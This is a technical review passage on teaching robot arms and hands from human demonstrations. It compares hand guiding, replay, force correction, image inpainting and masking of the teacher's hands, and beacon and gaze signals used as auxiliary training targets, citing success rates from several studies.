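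Hand guiding works better than joystick teaching for some tasks and worse for others. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm with a simple gripper, then had the arm repeat the recorded motions. For picking up a peg and dropping it into a bowl, 99.2% of the repetitions succeeded after joystick teaching and 88% after hand guiding. Hand guiding did slightly better for touching a measurement point with a probe (83% against 80.3%) and for wrapping a cable (58.1% against 53.1%). It was also much faster for the cable, at 24 seconds per demonstration against 65 with the joystick.

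The cup in the coffee task is more like the peg than the syringe. If the cup is sturdy and the robot has a simple gripper, a joystick may be good enough, and it keeps the teacher's hand out of the camera images.

Li and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per task and method, all from one person. Hand guiding gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass over, but not for pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle. In a separate study, 12 students found hand guiding less mentally demanding and less frustrating than teleoperation, but more physically demanding. Most would choose teleoperation for collecting large datasets. Li and colleagues therefore suggest adding a few hand-guided demonstrations to a larger teleoperated set. Mixing the two raised success by an average of 20% over comparable data from a single method. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave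 75% success, only five points more than 100 hand-guided ones, so the main benefit was less physical work.

### Repeating the motion with nobody present

With replay, a teacher can guide the robot by hand and still get images that don't show the teacher. After the demonstration, someone puts the objects back in their starting positions. The robot then repeats the motion by itself while its cameras and sensors record. *Ark* provides a tool for this and recommends it when the teacher appears in the camera frame or when the recorded forces include the teacher's push.

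Chen and colleagues' method, DexForce, shows what replay requires in a task with contact. Force sensors sit at the base of each robot fingertip, and the operator grips the finger above the sensor, so the grip does not affect the reading. From each recorded fingertip position and force, software computes a new target:

x_target = x_recorded + k_f · f

Here f is the force of the finger on the object, and k_f is a gain that the researchers tune by hand. Without the second term, the finger would touch the object but not press on it.

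The controller acts like a spring with stiffness k, so a finger resting at the recorded position presses with a force of k · k_f · f. Chen and colleagues used k = 310 and k_f = 0.0045, which makes the force about 1.4 times the measured one. In this simple model, a gain k_f of 1/310, or about 0.0032, would reproduce the measured force exactly. The precise gain did not matter much, because each of the six tasks tolerated a range of values and 0.0045 was within all six ranges. The ranges were narrowest for unscrewing a nut, opening an AirPods case and sliding a cube.

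During the replay, the robot records wrist-camera images that don't show the operator's hand, along with new positions and forces. The policy takes the new images and forces as inputs and learns to output the computed targets as actions. The force readings are particularly useful for opening the AirPods case, which the policy did in 17 of 30 trials with them and 1 of 30 with images alone.

Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they replayed only the recorded positions. The first replay failed for the sanitizer bottle, so they ran a second one that corrected for the position errors of the first. The robot then pressed the pump, but replay took twice as long and the recorded actions were jerky. This explains why hand guiding gave poor policies for that task.

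Replay gets harder as tasks get longer, and Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible for long ones. The robot follows the recorded targets without using its cameras to correct them. If the cup slips by a centimeter in the gripper, it stays a centimeter off for the rest of the replay, and the robot may miss the coffee machine. If each step of a task replays correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time.

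The results of Vanc and colleagues are consistent with this. Hand-guided motions replayed successfully 88% of the time for the short peg task and 58.1% of the time for the cable task. But the cable task was also the hardest to demonstrate, and some recordings were probably poor to begin with, so length is only part of the explanation. About 4% of all recordings were unsafe to replay repeatedly because the motion could have damaged the equipment.

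When a replay fails, someone has to either reset the scene and try again or discard the demonstration. Even a successful replay requires a second run on the robot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best choice for large-scale data collection. The method also limits use of the hand, since an operator can comfortably guide only two robot fingers at a time.

Using a leader arm avoids the need for replay. The teacher moves one robot, the leader, by hand while an identical follower copies it, and the system records the leader's positions as commands. If the follower's finger meets a surface, the leader's finger can keep moving, so the commanded position lies beyond the surface and the follower presses against it. The teacher feels the joint limits through the leader but may not feel the contact.

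### Adding the missing force during autonomous work

Zhang and colleagues' KineDex also avoids replay. It leaves the recorded positions unchanged and adds force when the robot works alone. During a demonstration, the teacher wears the robot hand almost like a glove, with straps on the backs of four of its fingers, and moves the robot's thumb with their other hand. The straps let the teacher push from behind while the fingertips, each with 120 sensing points, touch the object, so most of the measured force should come from that contact.

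The policy learns to predict both the joint positions and the force that each fingertip should apply. The controller then converts the predicted force into a position target:

target = current position + K · predicted force

It does this separately for the fingertip joint and the joint at the base of the finger, each with its own gain K. The gains are the same for all tasks. As in DexForce, a larger force puts the target deeper inside the object, so the finger pushes harder.

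To test this, the researchers ran KineDex autonomously with and without force control, using the same training. Over nine tasks with 20 trials each, the robot succeeded 74.4% of the time with force control and 16.7% without it. The effect depended strongly on the object. The robot picked up a light paper cup in all 20 trials with force control and in 16 without. It picked up a water bottle of about 200 grams in 17 trials with force control and in none without. Without force control, it also never succeeded at inserting pegs, plugging in a charger, squeezing toothpaste or pressing a syringe.

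The touch readings also helped as an input to the policy, but only for some tasks. Removing them lowered the average success rate by 26.7 percentage points for twisting a cap, squeezing toothpaste and pressing a syringe. The policy did slightly better without them when picking up an egg and inserting pegs, perhaps because the camera image is enough to judge how much force those tasks need.

Zhang and colleagues differ from DexForce mainly in when they make the correction. DexForce corrects the action labels before training, so the robot can replay the task and record images without the teacher. Zhang and colleagues correct the commands while the robot works autonomously. This works for long tasks, but the original images still show the teacher.

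### A cart that a person pushes and motors later drive

Walking with the robot leaves a trace in the recorded motion. For demonstrations, Yang and colleagues remove HALO's motorized base and mount the arms on an unpowered cart. Moving the cart takes a horizontal force of 2.3 newtons, compared with 47.3 for the complete robot and 13 for Mobile ALOHA, so the teacher can walk naturally and concentrate on the arms. Like the motorized base, the cart cannot roll sideways, because two of its wheels point in a fixed direction. The base can therefore follow any path the teacher takes with the cart.

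The recorded wheel speeds are still not suitable as motor commands, because the cart and the base respond differently. Sensors on the cart measure the speeds of the left and right wheels, u_L and u_R. An affine map, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, converts them into a forward velocity v and a turning velocity ω for the base:

v = k₁ · u_L + k₂ · u_R + d₁

ω = k₃ · u_L + k₄ · u_R + d₂

For an ideal cart whose wheels are a distance b apart, geometry gives v = (u_L + u_R)/2 and ω = (u_R − u_L)/b. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the four weights and two constants from paired wheel measurements and velocity commands collected on the complete robot. The fitted values can account for small differences from the ideal cart, such as in wheel size.

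The policy outputs these velocities directly. If it used positions instead, the software would have to add up the estimated motion over time, and small errors would accumulate.

The other correction is needed because the cart moves as soon as the teacher pushes it, but the motorized base takes a moment to respond to a command. The researchers estimate this delay by comparing commanded velocities with the motion that the base's sensors measure, then shift the training data to compensate. Without the shift, the arms get ahead of the base. At the walking speed in the chair task, about 0.7 meters per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds would put the base 14 centimeters behind, enough for the grippers to miss the back of the chair.

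With both corrections and the edited images, the policy completed a six-stage task in 11 of 15 trials. The task included fetching a box, filling it and carrying it to a conveyor. Policies trained on data collected for the same amount of time with Mobile ALOHA or virtual reality failed at this task. Yang and colleagues illustrate how the robot fails when the delay is ignored, but they do not measure how much either motion correction adds to the success rate.

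## Editing camera images so that teaching and deployment look alike

After hand guiding, KineDex and HALO remove the teacher's hands from the camera images before training. Both use inpainting, which replaces the pixels showing the hands with a computed guess at what lies behind them. Unlike replay, inpainting needs no second run on the robot. Its weakness is that the guessed pixels often lie right beside the object the robot has to grasp.

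### Removing a hand from a video

The software first needs a mask, a second image that marks which pixels belong to the hand. Let M be 1 for those pixels and 0 for all others, let I be the original image, and let B be the computed background. For every pixel, the edited image is then

I_edit = (1 − M) · I + M · B

A mask that is too small leaves a rim of skin around the hole, and one that is too large erases part of the cup.

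To find the hand, Zhang and colleagues obtain masks of the operator's body parts from Grounded-SAM, which outlines whatever a text description names. Yang and colleagues use CaRE-Ego, a model specialized for hands filmed from a first-person viewpoint. They run it only on selected frames, where it marks the left and right hands separately.

HALO's software next tracks the hand through the rest of the video. It cuts each video into overlapping segments and passes CaRE-Ego's masks to SAM2, a model that tracks an object from a starting mask. Within each segment, SAM2 tracks the hand backward from the last frame with a valid detection, then forward from the first, so the masks also cover frames before the first detection and after the last. Where two segments overlap, the software blends their masks so that the outline does not jump. It then deletes isolated specks, fills holes, and enlarges the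 mask slightly to catch the edges of the hand. Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable tracking or clean-up.

Next, the software fills the hole. If the teacher's hand passes in front of the sugar box for a second, the software can copy the missing pixels from earlier or later frames that show the box. It works out where to put them using optical flow, an estimate of how each point in the image moves from one frame to the next. KineDex uses ProPainter, which works this way. HALO uses DiffuEraser, which combines copying with a diffusion model that can generate plausible content for areas that no frame shows.

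Hand guiding often hides part of the robot for the whole demonstration, because the teacher holds the same part from start to finish. In KineDex, the teacher's fingers lie along the backs of the robot's fingers throughout, so the software has to infer what is underneath. Zhang and colleagues note that their inpainting model was not trained on robot images and may not remove the hand perfectly.

HALO's software finally blends the repaired areas into the original frames. Someone should then check the result, especially the frames around each grasp. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DexUMI*, used SAM2 and ProPainter to remove a device that the teacher wore on one hand, but SAM2 sometimes missed small parts of the device and some of the filled areas stayed blurry. The masks were better or easier to produce because the teacher wore green gloves that matched the device and began every recording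 with the same gesture, so that the same starting points for SAM2 worked each time.

The procedure is much the same for Dai and colleagues' printed tags. A tag covers far less of the image than two hands do, but it sits on the object the policy has to find.

### Two experiments with and without the hands

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the unedited KineDex images. These policies failed in all 20 trials on each of the nine tasks, and the robot moved in ways that made no sense for the task. KineDex's average success rate of 74.4% therefore depended on the inpainting.

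Yang and colleagues made the same comparison for HALO's chair-pushing task. The policy trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 55% of the time when the images showed the teacher's hands and 85% when they did not. The timing of the robot's control had an even larger effect. Success never exceeded 35% in the versions where the robot paused to compute its next actions.

Removing the hands from the images helped in both experiments, but the policies trained with the hands in view did far better in HALO than in KineDex. One possible reason is pretraining. For HALO, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅, which had already learned from recordings of other robots. For KineDex, Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, a Diffusion Policy, on about 100 to 150 demonstrations per task. They do not say whether its image encoder started from pretrained weights. If it did not, then before deployment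 the encoder had only processed images of the robot with a person attached to it.

Pretraining mattered in HALO. On the Lego task, the policy that started from the pretrained π₀.₅ succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a policy with the same architecture that started from a general vision-language model. But this comparison did not vary whether the hands were in the images, so it does not show that pretraining protects a policy when the hands disappear.

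The cameras differed too. KineDex's front camera records much of the operator's body, while the main intrusion in HALO's head and wrist images is the teacher's hands. More of KineDex's image may therefore change when the person leaves.

A third possible explanation is task difficulty, since the back of a chair is a more forgiving target than a power socket. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because KineDex policies trained on unedited images also failed every time at picking up a paper cup, the easiest of the nine tasks for policies trained on inpainted images.

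No study has trained both kinds of policy on the same hand-guided recordings, with and without the hands, so the contribution of each factor is unknown.

### Drawing a robot where a glove was

When a teacher guides the robot by hand, the robot is already in the camera image. If the teacher instead works with bare hands or wears a device in place of the robot, removing the hand from the image leaves a cup that appears to rise by itself. The engineer then has to draw the robot into every frame.

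In DexUMI, the teacher wears an exoskeleton, a jointed frame around the fingers that moves like the robot hand it replaces. A wide-angle camera sits under the wrist, in the same position on the exoskeleton as on the robot. Xu and colleagues then edit the video in four steps:

1. SAM2 marks the teacher's hand and the exoskeleton in each frame.
2. ProPainter fills the marked area with background.
3. The real robot hand, without its arm, repeats the recorded finger movements while a camera films it, and SAM2 cuts the hand out of this second video.
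4. The software pastes the robot hand into the filled background.

The third step is a replay, which is easier than in DexForce because the hand moves in empty space and no object can slip.

The difficult part of the fourth step is occlusion, meaning that one thing hides another. When the teacher grasps a cup, some fingers are behind it. The second video shows the robot's fingers in full, since there is no cup in front of them, and pasting all of them in would put every finger in front of the cup. Xu and colleagues therefore paste only the pixels that lie in both masks:

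visible robot hand = exoskeleton mask ∩ robot mask

Where the cup hides an exoskeleton finger, the exoskeleton mask has a gap, so the edited image omits the corresponding part of the robot's finger and keeps the cup in front.

This works only if the exoskeleton covers at least the area the robot hand would cover. Otherwise the intersection removes parts of the robot's fingers that nothing hides. For one of their two robot hands, the researchers therefore made the last link of each exoskeleton finger 3 millimeters longer than the optimal design and widened the thumb to close gaps in its outline. They also reduced the range of each joint by 5 degrees to allow for the printed parts bending.

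The edited images still have flaws. The light on the pasted hand can differ from the light in the scene. Because the robot's joints have some play, the same motor command puts a finger in a slightly different position when the hand is opening than when it is closing, so a pasted finger may not be exactly where the exoskeleton's finger was. To make the policy less sensitive to such errors, the researchers randomly blurred the training images, changed their colors, and turned some of them gray. They did not measure how much this helped.

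They did measure the value of the editing as a whole. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task for policies without touch readings. In the green-mask version, the software paints plain green over the exoskeleton in the training images and over the robot hand in the live images.

| Task | Robot hand drawn in | Green mask | Unedited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a small cube in a cup | 95% | 60% | 20% |
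| Opening an egg carton | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Picking up tweezers | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moving tea leaves with the tweezers | 90% | 50% | 5% |

The last column shows that, with the same robot and the same kind of training, leaving the images unedited lowered success by 15 percentage points for picking up tweezers and 85 points for the egg carton. The task alone can therefore change the size of the drop by as much as the whole difference between the two hand-guiding studies, KineDex and HALO, although this does not prove that the task caused that difference.

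### Putting the fingers behind the object

DexUMI can tell which parts of the robot hand to hide behind the object from which parts of the exoskeleton are hidden, because the two have almost the same outline. A bare human hand has a different outline, so the software needs another way to determine which parts of the robot belong behind the object. Three methods from October and November 2026 try to solve this problem.

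Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *DexStitch*, use contact. From ordinary color video, a model estimates which of the teacher's fingers touch the object. The software moves the fingertips of a virtual robot hand toward the same contact points and assumes that the thumb is in front of the object and the other touching fingers are behind it. It then builds each image from four layers, starting at the back:

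1. the inpainted background
2. the robot fingers that the object hides
3. the object, copied from the original frame
4. the rest of the robot

The third layer comes from the original image because inpainting alters the area where the hand met the object. Choi and colleagues compared the images only by eye. Without the contact step, the robot hand covered the object and seemed to hover over it. Their thumb rule does not hold for pinch grasps or grasps from above, which rules out many ways of picking up a cup.

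They also tested how far the edited videos could replace real robot data. In sequences of four household tasks, policies trained only on edited videos succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 35% for those trained only on 32 teleoperated demonstrations and 77.5% for those trained on both. The edited videos were useful, but only in combination with real recordings. The experiment does not show whether the images or the estimated robot actions were the weaker part of the edited data.

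Cheng, He and Zhu (2026), in *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions*, use depth to decide whether the scene or the rendered gripper appears in front. They first remove the human hand, which would otherwise be the closest thing to the camera and wrongly hide the gripper. They then estimate how far each remaining point is from the camera and keep the scene in front wherever it is closer than the gripper. A separate contact step estimates where the thumb and an opposing finger touch the object, and places the gripper's two jaws there.

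Of the three studies, only theirs measures how these corrections affect a robot's performance. They trained the image encoder on the edited videos and used 50 robot demonstrations per task to teach the robot the actions. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The extra objects appeared only in testing.

| Training | Familiar scene | Scene with extra objects |
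|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 42.25% | 16.5% |
| With edited videos, both corrections | 68% | 45.75% |
| Without the contact step | 70.75% | 30.25% |
| Without the depth step | 66.25% | 35.75% |

In the familiar scene, the corrections made almost no difference, and the version without the contact step did slightly better. With extra objects in view, each correction added 10 points or more. The edited videos trained only the encoder, so these results reflect the quality of its features. Bad edits might reduce performance more if a policy copied its actions directly from the videos.

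In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) mask the human arm in selected frames and, instead of pasting, have a generative model fill the masked area with the target robot. The model works from a reference image of the robot and a sketch of the hand's skeleton. A second model generates the frames in between, and a third estimates the robot's actions from the finished video. The policy can then run on unedited live images.

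The images were checked by passing them through the policy's own image encoder and computing a statistical distance between their features and those of real robot videos. The distance was 125.5 for unedited human videos and 32.7 for the generated robot videos. Pasting in a rendered robot roughly halved the distance from the unedited videos, while masking the arm hardly changed it. This test is somewhat unfair to masking and pasting, because those methods also edit the images the robot sees at deployment, so their training images don't need to resemble raw ones.

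On seven tasks with no robot demonstrations, adding the generated videos to the training data raised average success from 3.1% to 73% on one robot and from 1% to 46.9% on another. Two older methods that mask the arm or paste in a robot stayed below 10%. The gain reflects better actions as well as better images, because Lee and colleagues also improved the actions. In a simulated copy of the scene, their estimated actions completed the task in 69.7% of 66 episodes, compared with 34.8% for actions computed from the position of the human hand.

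### Editing the live images too

Perfect removal would turn the guided observation into the unguided one. If e stands for the edit, the goal is

e(o(s, c)) ≈ o(s, ∅)

An engineer who also edits the live images, with a second edit e′, can settle for less:

e(o(s, c)) ≈ e′(o(s, ∅))

The two edited images have to match each other but do not have to look natural. The edit must also preserve the scene information the policy needs. Covering both images with black would make them match but remove all of that information.

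EgoMimic, a system that trains on human and robot recordings together, blacks out the human or robot arm in each image and then draws a red line along it. Shadow, a method for transferring a policy from one robot to another, covers each robot with a combined silhouette of both, in training and at deployment.

*Phantom* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) adapts both ideas to a harder problem, in which a person demonstrates with bare hands and the training data contain no robot. Its own method removes the human arm by inpainting and draws a virtual robot in the same pose, using a depth camera to determine which objects are in front of the robot and which are behind it. At deployment, it draws the virtual robot over the real one because the two differ slightly in color and texture. The version based on Shadow covers the human arm with a black mask and also draws the virtual robot. The version based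 on EgoMimic uses the black mask and the red line. Each result in the table comes from 25 trials.

| Task | Inpainting and virtual robot | Black mask and virtual robot | Black mask and red line | No editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a book in a box | 92% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacking two cups | 72% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Tying a rope to a cleat | 64% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a box onto another side | 72% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
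| Sweeping up more than four of six pieces | 40% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

Inpainting and black masks did about equally well overall. The red line failed completely, but this did not test EgoMimic as a whole, because the original system also trains on robot demonstrations, which make up 41% of its data on average, and its robot arm is positioned much like a human arm. When Lee and colleagues combined EgoMimic's editing with robot demonstrations, success on familiar tasks was close to that from robot demonstrations alone (50% against 47.3% on one robot, and 63.4% against 69.6% on the other).

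Another comparison by Lepert and colleagues shows why the training images and live images have to be edited to match. They trained policies for a sweeping task and tested them in a lounge that was not in the training data. When a black mask replaced the human arm in the training images but the live images had no mask, the robot succeeded in 60% of 25 trials. When the live images were masked too, it succeeded in 76%. With inpainted training images instead of masked ones, it succeeded in 84%.

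The mask is awkward to produce in the live images because they contain no human arm to trace. Lepert and colleagues trained a generative model to predict the outline the arm would have at each position of the robot. Running the model made each trial take 73% longer on average.

*Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) instead computes the mask from geometry. The robot's joint angles and the shapes of its parts determine where the gripper appears in the wrist camera's image, so no model has to recognize it. The image encoder divides the image into 256 square patches, and the software blocks the rest of the network from using any patch that is more than half masked. The method does this in both training and deployment, and it leaves the external camera's images unchanged.

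Cloak is meant to let a policy trained with one gripper work with another. On the original gripper, masking lowered the average progress through four types of task only slightly, from 89.3% to 88%. On a five-fingered hand that the policy had never used, the masked version reached 81.8% and the unmasked version 54.4%, over 48 trials each.

The green mask in DexUMI was much more harmful than the one in Cloak. One likely reason is that Cloak's policy also receives the robot's joint positions and a view from an external camera. The DexUMI policies in that comparison had only the wrist image, so hiding the hand also hid where the fingers were. Differences between the outlines of the exoskeleton and the robot hand may also have contributed.

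Nobody has tested Cloak on hand-guided demonstrations. The mask would have to cover the teacher's hand as well as the gripper, and it would probably hide much of the cup at the moment of the grasp.

### A smear can become the new cue

Suppose the teacher's hand surrounds the gripper as it closes on the cup, and inpainting replaces the hand with a faint blur. In every demonstration, the blur moves with the gripper and reaches the cup just before the gripper closes. A policy could learn to close the gripper when the blur reaches the cup. The blur, like the hand, is absent during autonomous work, so the editing would have replaced one missing cue with another.

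No study has directly tested whether policies do this. The closest evidence comes from the sweeping task in the lounge, where Lepert and colleagues also tried a simple inpainting tool that left visible traces. The robot succeeded in 19 of 25 trials with this tool and 21 of 25 with the better one. Lepert and colleagues suggest that the traces varied enough for the policy to learn to ignore them. But the virtual robot covered part of the repaired area in those images, whereas after hand guiding the traces lie on and around the real robot, where nothing covers them. KineDex's results show that imperfect inpainting can be good enough, but they don't show how much better perfect inpainting would be.

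The outline of an edited region can also reveal what was there. Piseno and colleagues randomly added shapes to their training masks and cut holes in them, so that the policy would not get used to the silhouette of one gripper. Without these changes, progress on the five-fingered hand fell from 81.8% to 65.1%. A version modeled on Shadow, which added the outline of the new hand to the training masks, reached 72.1%. Lee and colleagues similarly enlarge and smooth the mask before their model fills it, so that its outline does not show whether the arm was human or robot. They do not test this step separately.

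Inpainting can also destroy details of the contact between hand and object. Choi and colleagues saw this in their images, so they copied the object from the original frame, but they did not measure how this affected the robot. The contact step that Cheng and colleagues tested corrects the gripper's position but does not restore the damaged pixels. Touch readings may make up for some of the loss, since they need no inpainting. When the DexUMI robot had to pick up salt from a bowl that blocked most of its camera's view, adding touch readings raised success from 15% to 75%. In that task, however, the contact was hidden by the bowl rather than by inpainting.

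Heavier occlusion may also be a problem, but its effect hasn't been measured. If two hands cover the cup for most of a demonstration, few frames show what is behind them, so the software has to generate more of the image. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to perform worse in such cases and suggest fine-tuning the inpainting model on robot images.

Wrong masks cause the most trouble in live images, because nobody can fix them before the policy acts. Lepert and colleagues saw this problem with their generated arm outlines, whose angle changed from frame to frame, so they added a second, randomly shifted outline to each training image. Success rose from 40% to 52% at stacking cups and from 88% to 92% at putting away the book.

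Piseno and colleagues criticize masks from learned segmentation models for similar reasons. These models sometimes label an object as part of the robot, leave part of the robot uncovered, or fail on thin structures. The researchers did not test Cloak with such a model, so the effect of these errors is unknown. Their geometric masks also have limits. The camera positions recorded in the training data were too inaccurate to use, so the researchers had to re-estimate them for each episode and enlarge the masks slightly to allow for the remaining error. The mask can also hide part of an object close to the gripper, because it blocks whole patches of 14 by 14 pixels.

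## Using markers and gaze as training targets instead of inputs

Inpainting can remove a marker from the camera images, but the recordings still contain the marker's readings, which give the cup's position at each time step. If the policy receives these readings as inputs, it will probably learn to depend on them, like the two-input policy that moved only a tenth of the distance without its marker. Deleting the readings would avoid this but lose the information the teacher attached the marker to provide.

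The alternative is to use the readings as training targets. The policy receives only the camera images and joint angles it will have at deployment, and an extra loss term trains the encoder to produce features that predict the marker's reading. The policy therefore still has all its inputs when the teacher removes the marker.

Using markers and gaze as training targets can improve the encoder, but it cannot supply information that is missing from the image. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, training the encoder to predict a beacon's reading may even push it toward irrelevant details that happen to correlate with the reading.

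### How RECON trains on beacon readings

RECON, which Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues developed for their radio beacons, has three networks. A feature network f turns the observation o into features z. A policy network π computes the action a from these features and the robot's joint state x. A beacon network h predicts the beacon's reading b from the features alone. Training adjusts all three together to minimize

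L = −average of [log π(a | x, z) + log h(b | z)], with z = f(o)

The action term is ordinary behavior cloning for a policy that outputs probabilities. The beacon term is large when h assigns a low probability to the position the beacon reported. If h assumes Gaussian errors with a fixed variance, this term amounts to the squared distance between the predicted and reported positions. Both terms change the feature network, but the policy never receives b, and the engineer can discard h after training.

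Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues derive the beacon term from mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the reading:

I(b; z) = H(b) − H(b | z)

The entropy H(b) depends only on where the beacon was during the recordings, so training can raise the mutual information I(b; z) only by making b easier to predict from z. The beacon term gives a lower bound on I(b; z) because h only approximates the true distribution of b.

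High mutual information means that the features contain the beacon's position, but they can also contain other information, which most tasks need. RECON therefore requires more features than there are numbers in the beacon reading. To see what can happen without the extra features, suppose the right action depends equally on the cup's position p and its handle's angle q, so that a = (p + q)/√2, where p and q are independent and each have a variance of 1. The beacon measures only p. The encoder has a single feature, a weighted sum of p and q, and the loss is the action error plus λ times the error in predicting p.

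| Weight λ of the beacon term | Action error with one feature | Action error with two features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0 |

A policy given only the cup's position would have an error of 0.5, so at λ = 10 the feature contains almost no information about the handle. With two features, the encoder can keep p and q separately and satisfy both terms of the loss. But spare features can also encode the position of an irrelevant bowl, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from using it.

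### Play data

The beacon term alone may not teach the encoder to distinguish the marked object from its neighbors. If a bowl always stands in the same place beside the plate, the encoder can predict the reading of a beacon on the plate just as well by finding the bowl.

Play data, which are extra recordings of scenes with beacon readings but no demonstrated actions, can break this link. RECON uses them only in the beacon term. In an experiment with a real robot, the teacher left the beacon at the plate and moved the bowl around for four seconds, which produced 40 pairs of images and readings. An encoder that locates the plate by looking for the bowl gets these pairs wrong. Recording them is much quicker than giving new demonstrations with the bowl moved.

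Play data also add variety in beacon positions. Objects in a demonstration often stand still until the robot grasps them, so 150 images may contain only one position.

In simulation, the value of play data depended on the task and on what the beacon measured. The baseline had the same feature and policy networks but no beacon term. When the robot had to reach the middle one of three objects in a row, beacons that reported a position beat the baseline with or without play data, while beacons that reported only a distance needed play data to beat it. In a harder task, moving the rightmost of four scattered objects to another bin, only position readings combined with play data gave a lower action error than the baseline. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues explain that the distance to a scattered object does not always indicate where it is. Both simulations gave the robot a list of object positions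 instead of images, so they did not test whether an encoder can find the objects in images.

### Misplaced and noisy beacons

A third simulation did use images. Four objects moved in a circle, and the robot had to get away from the red one. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues trained policies on ten demonstrations with the beacon in different places and measured how far the robot ended up from the red object.

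A beacon on the red object gave the best results. The policy also beat the baseline when the beacon reported only one of the red object's two coordinates, or when the beacon was on a neighboring object. The policy did not beat the baseline when the researchers put the beacon on a randomly chosen object before each demonstration.

The neighbor probably helped because it moved around the circle with the red object, so its position was informative about the red object's. In a kitchen, a beacon on the sugar box would be less useful if the box stood somewhere new each time. When the beacon was placed at random, the image did not show which object had it, so the best prediction under squared error would be the average position of all four objects, which is nearly useless for avoiding one of them. A teacher who always marks the same slightly wrong object may therefore do less damage than one who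 keeps changing objects.

RECON's noise tests used the same simulation. The policy still outperformed the baseline under moderate noise (standard deviation 2.5) but fell behind it under strong noise (standard deviation 6.5). For comparison, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues plot average final distances from the red object of between about 13 and 17, presumably in the same units.

### The toast experiment

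The real robot had to carry a piece of toast to a blue plate while ignoring a red bowl. An expert steered the arm with a joystick, and a camera filmed the table from above. After four demonstrations, the baseline had linked the robot's movements to both the plate and the bowl, so it made errors when the bowl moved. With the beacon term and play data, the robot delivered the toast accurately.

Four demonstrations took 66.4 seconds. Attaching the beacon at two plate positions added 4.6 seconds and the play data another 4, for a total of 75 seconds. The baseline was still somewhat behind RECON after six demonstrations, which take 99.6 seconds. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues conclude that it needs more than six to match RECON, though they did not test a larger number.

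By this count, the beacon saved at least 25 seconds of teaching, but the task was easy to teach with a beacon. During testing, the plate was always at the left or right edge of the table, so the robot mainly had to tell two positions apart and ignore the bowl. The beacon could save more or less time in a task where the object can be anywhere.

### A visible beacon is still in the images

The policy never receives the beacon's reading, but its input images may still show the beacon. In the toast experiment, the beacon lay near the plate under an overhead camera. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues do not describe hiding it from the camera or removing it from the recorded images.

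Using the beacon reading as a target could make this problem worse, because the most direct way to predict a beacon's position from an image is to look for the beacon. An encoder that learns to do this will have a very low beacon loss in training but will fail to predict the position once the teacher removes the beacon. Play data do not correct this, because the beacon is in those images too.

The robot performed well after the teacher removed the beacon, so the encoder cannot have relied entirely on the beacon's board. But no experiment compared a visible beacon with a hidden one, and some of RECON's remaining error may come from the board's disappearance from the images. Hiding the beacon avoids this problem. For printed tags, Dai and colleagues inpaint the tags out of the images before training some of the features to equal the tag readings.

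### Training on where the teacher looked

Gaze avoids this problem because a gaze tracker leaves no trace in the robot's images. A beacon gives an object's position, but a gaze point only marks the part of the image the teacher was looking at, so gaze methods compare where the teacher looked with where the network is most active.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, first turn the gaze points into a mask. For image i, they add up bell-shaped spots centered on the gaze points of that image and its neighbors in time:

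mask = Σ α^|j| · N(gaze point at i + j, variance γ²β^(−2|j|)), for j from −k to k

Since α and β are below 1, gaze points from images further away in time produce fainter and wider spots. With α = 0.7, a spot from three images away is about a third as strong as one from the current image. The mask can include gaze points from later images because training happens after recording ends, and they are useful because people often look at an object shortly before they need it. Software then rescales the mask to values between 0 and 1.

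To see where the network is active, GABRIL takes the outputs of the encoder's last convolutional layer, which are still arranged like an image. It averages their absolute values at each location, applies a softmax so that the values sum to one, and enlarges the result to the size of the original image. Calling this map m and the gaze mask g, the total loss is

L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) · Σ ‖m(oᵢ) − gᵢ‖²

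where L_BC is the behavior cloning loss, N is the number of images and M the number of pixels in each mask.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that distractors cannot affect the policy if they never affect the teacher's gaze and the features contain exactly the same information as the gaze mask. They point out that neither condition holds in practice, because even experts get distracted and gaze alone is not enough to act on. A driver's gaze shows where the traffic light is, for example, but not whether it is red. As in RECON, the features have to contain more than the target, so the proof gives a reason to use the loss but doesn't guarantee that the policy will ignore distractors.

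In tests on 15 Atari games, with 1,160 minutes of recorded play, GABRIL scored on average 13% higher than behavior cloning, while the best earlier method that used gaze in an extra loss term gained 5.2%. When the player's previous action was drawn on the screen as a number, the gains were 27.1% for GABRIL and 12.8% for the earlier method. (The paper's headline figure of 179% compares gains of this kind, not scores.) OREO, which uses no gaze and randomly hides whole objects during training, also gained 13% in the normal games, but only 11.3% in the games with the added number.

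The same results suggest that a gaze target is a weak substitute for removing a misleading input. In 11 of the 15 games, the policy trained with a gaze target and with the number on the screen scored lower than plain behavior cloning without the number. In DemonAttack, for instance, the number reduced the behavior cloning score from 734 to 263, and adding the gaze target raised it only to 437. An engineer who knows that the images contain a marker or a hand should still remove it.

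### How strongly to weight gaze

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot arms. The researchers recorded 12,000 teleoperated demonstrations from 20 people while an eye tracker measured where they looked on a screen. The screen showed the view from one of the robot's three cameras at a time. Software used depth measurements and matching image details to transfer each gaze point to the other two views.

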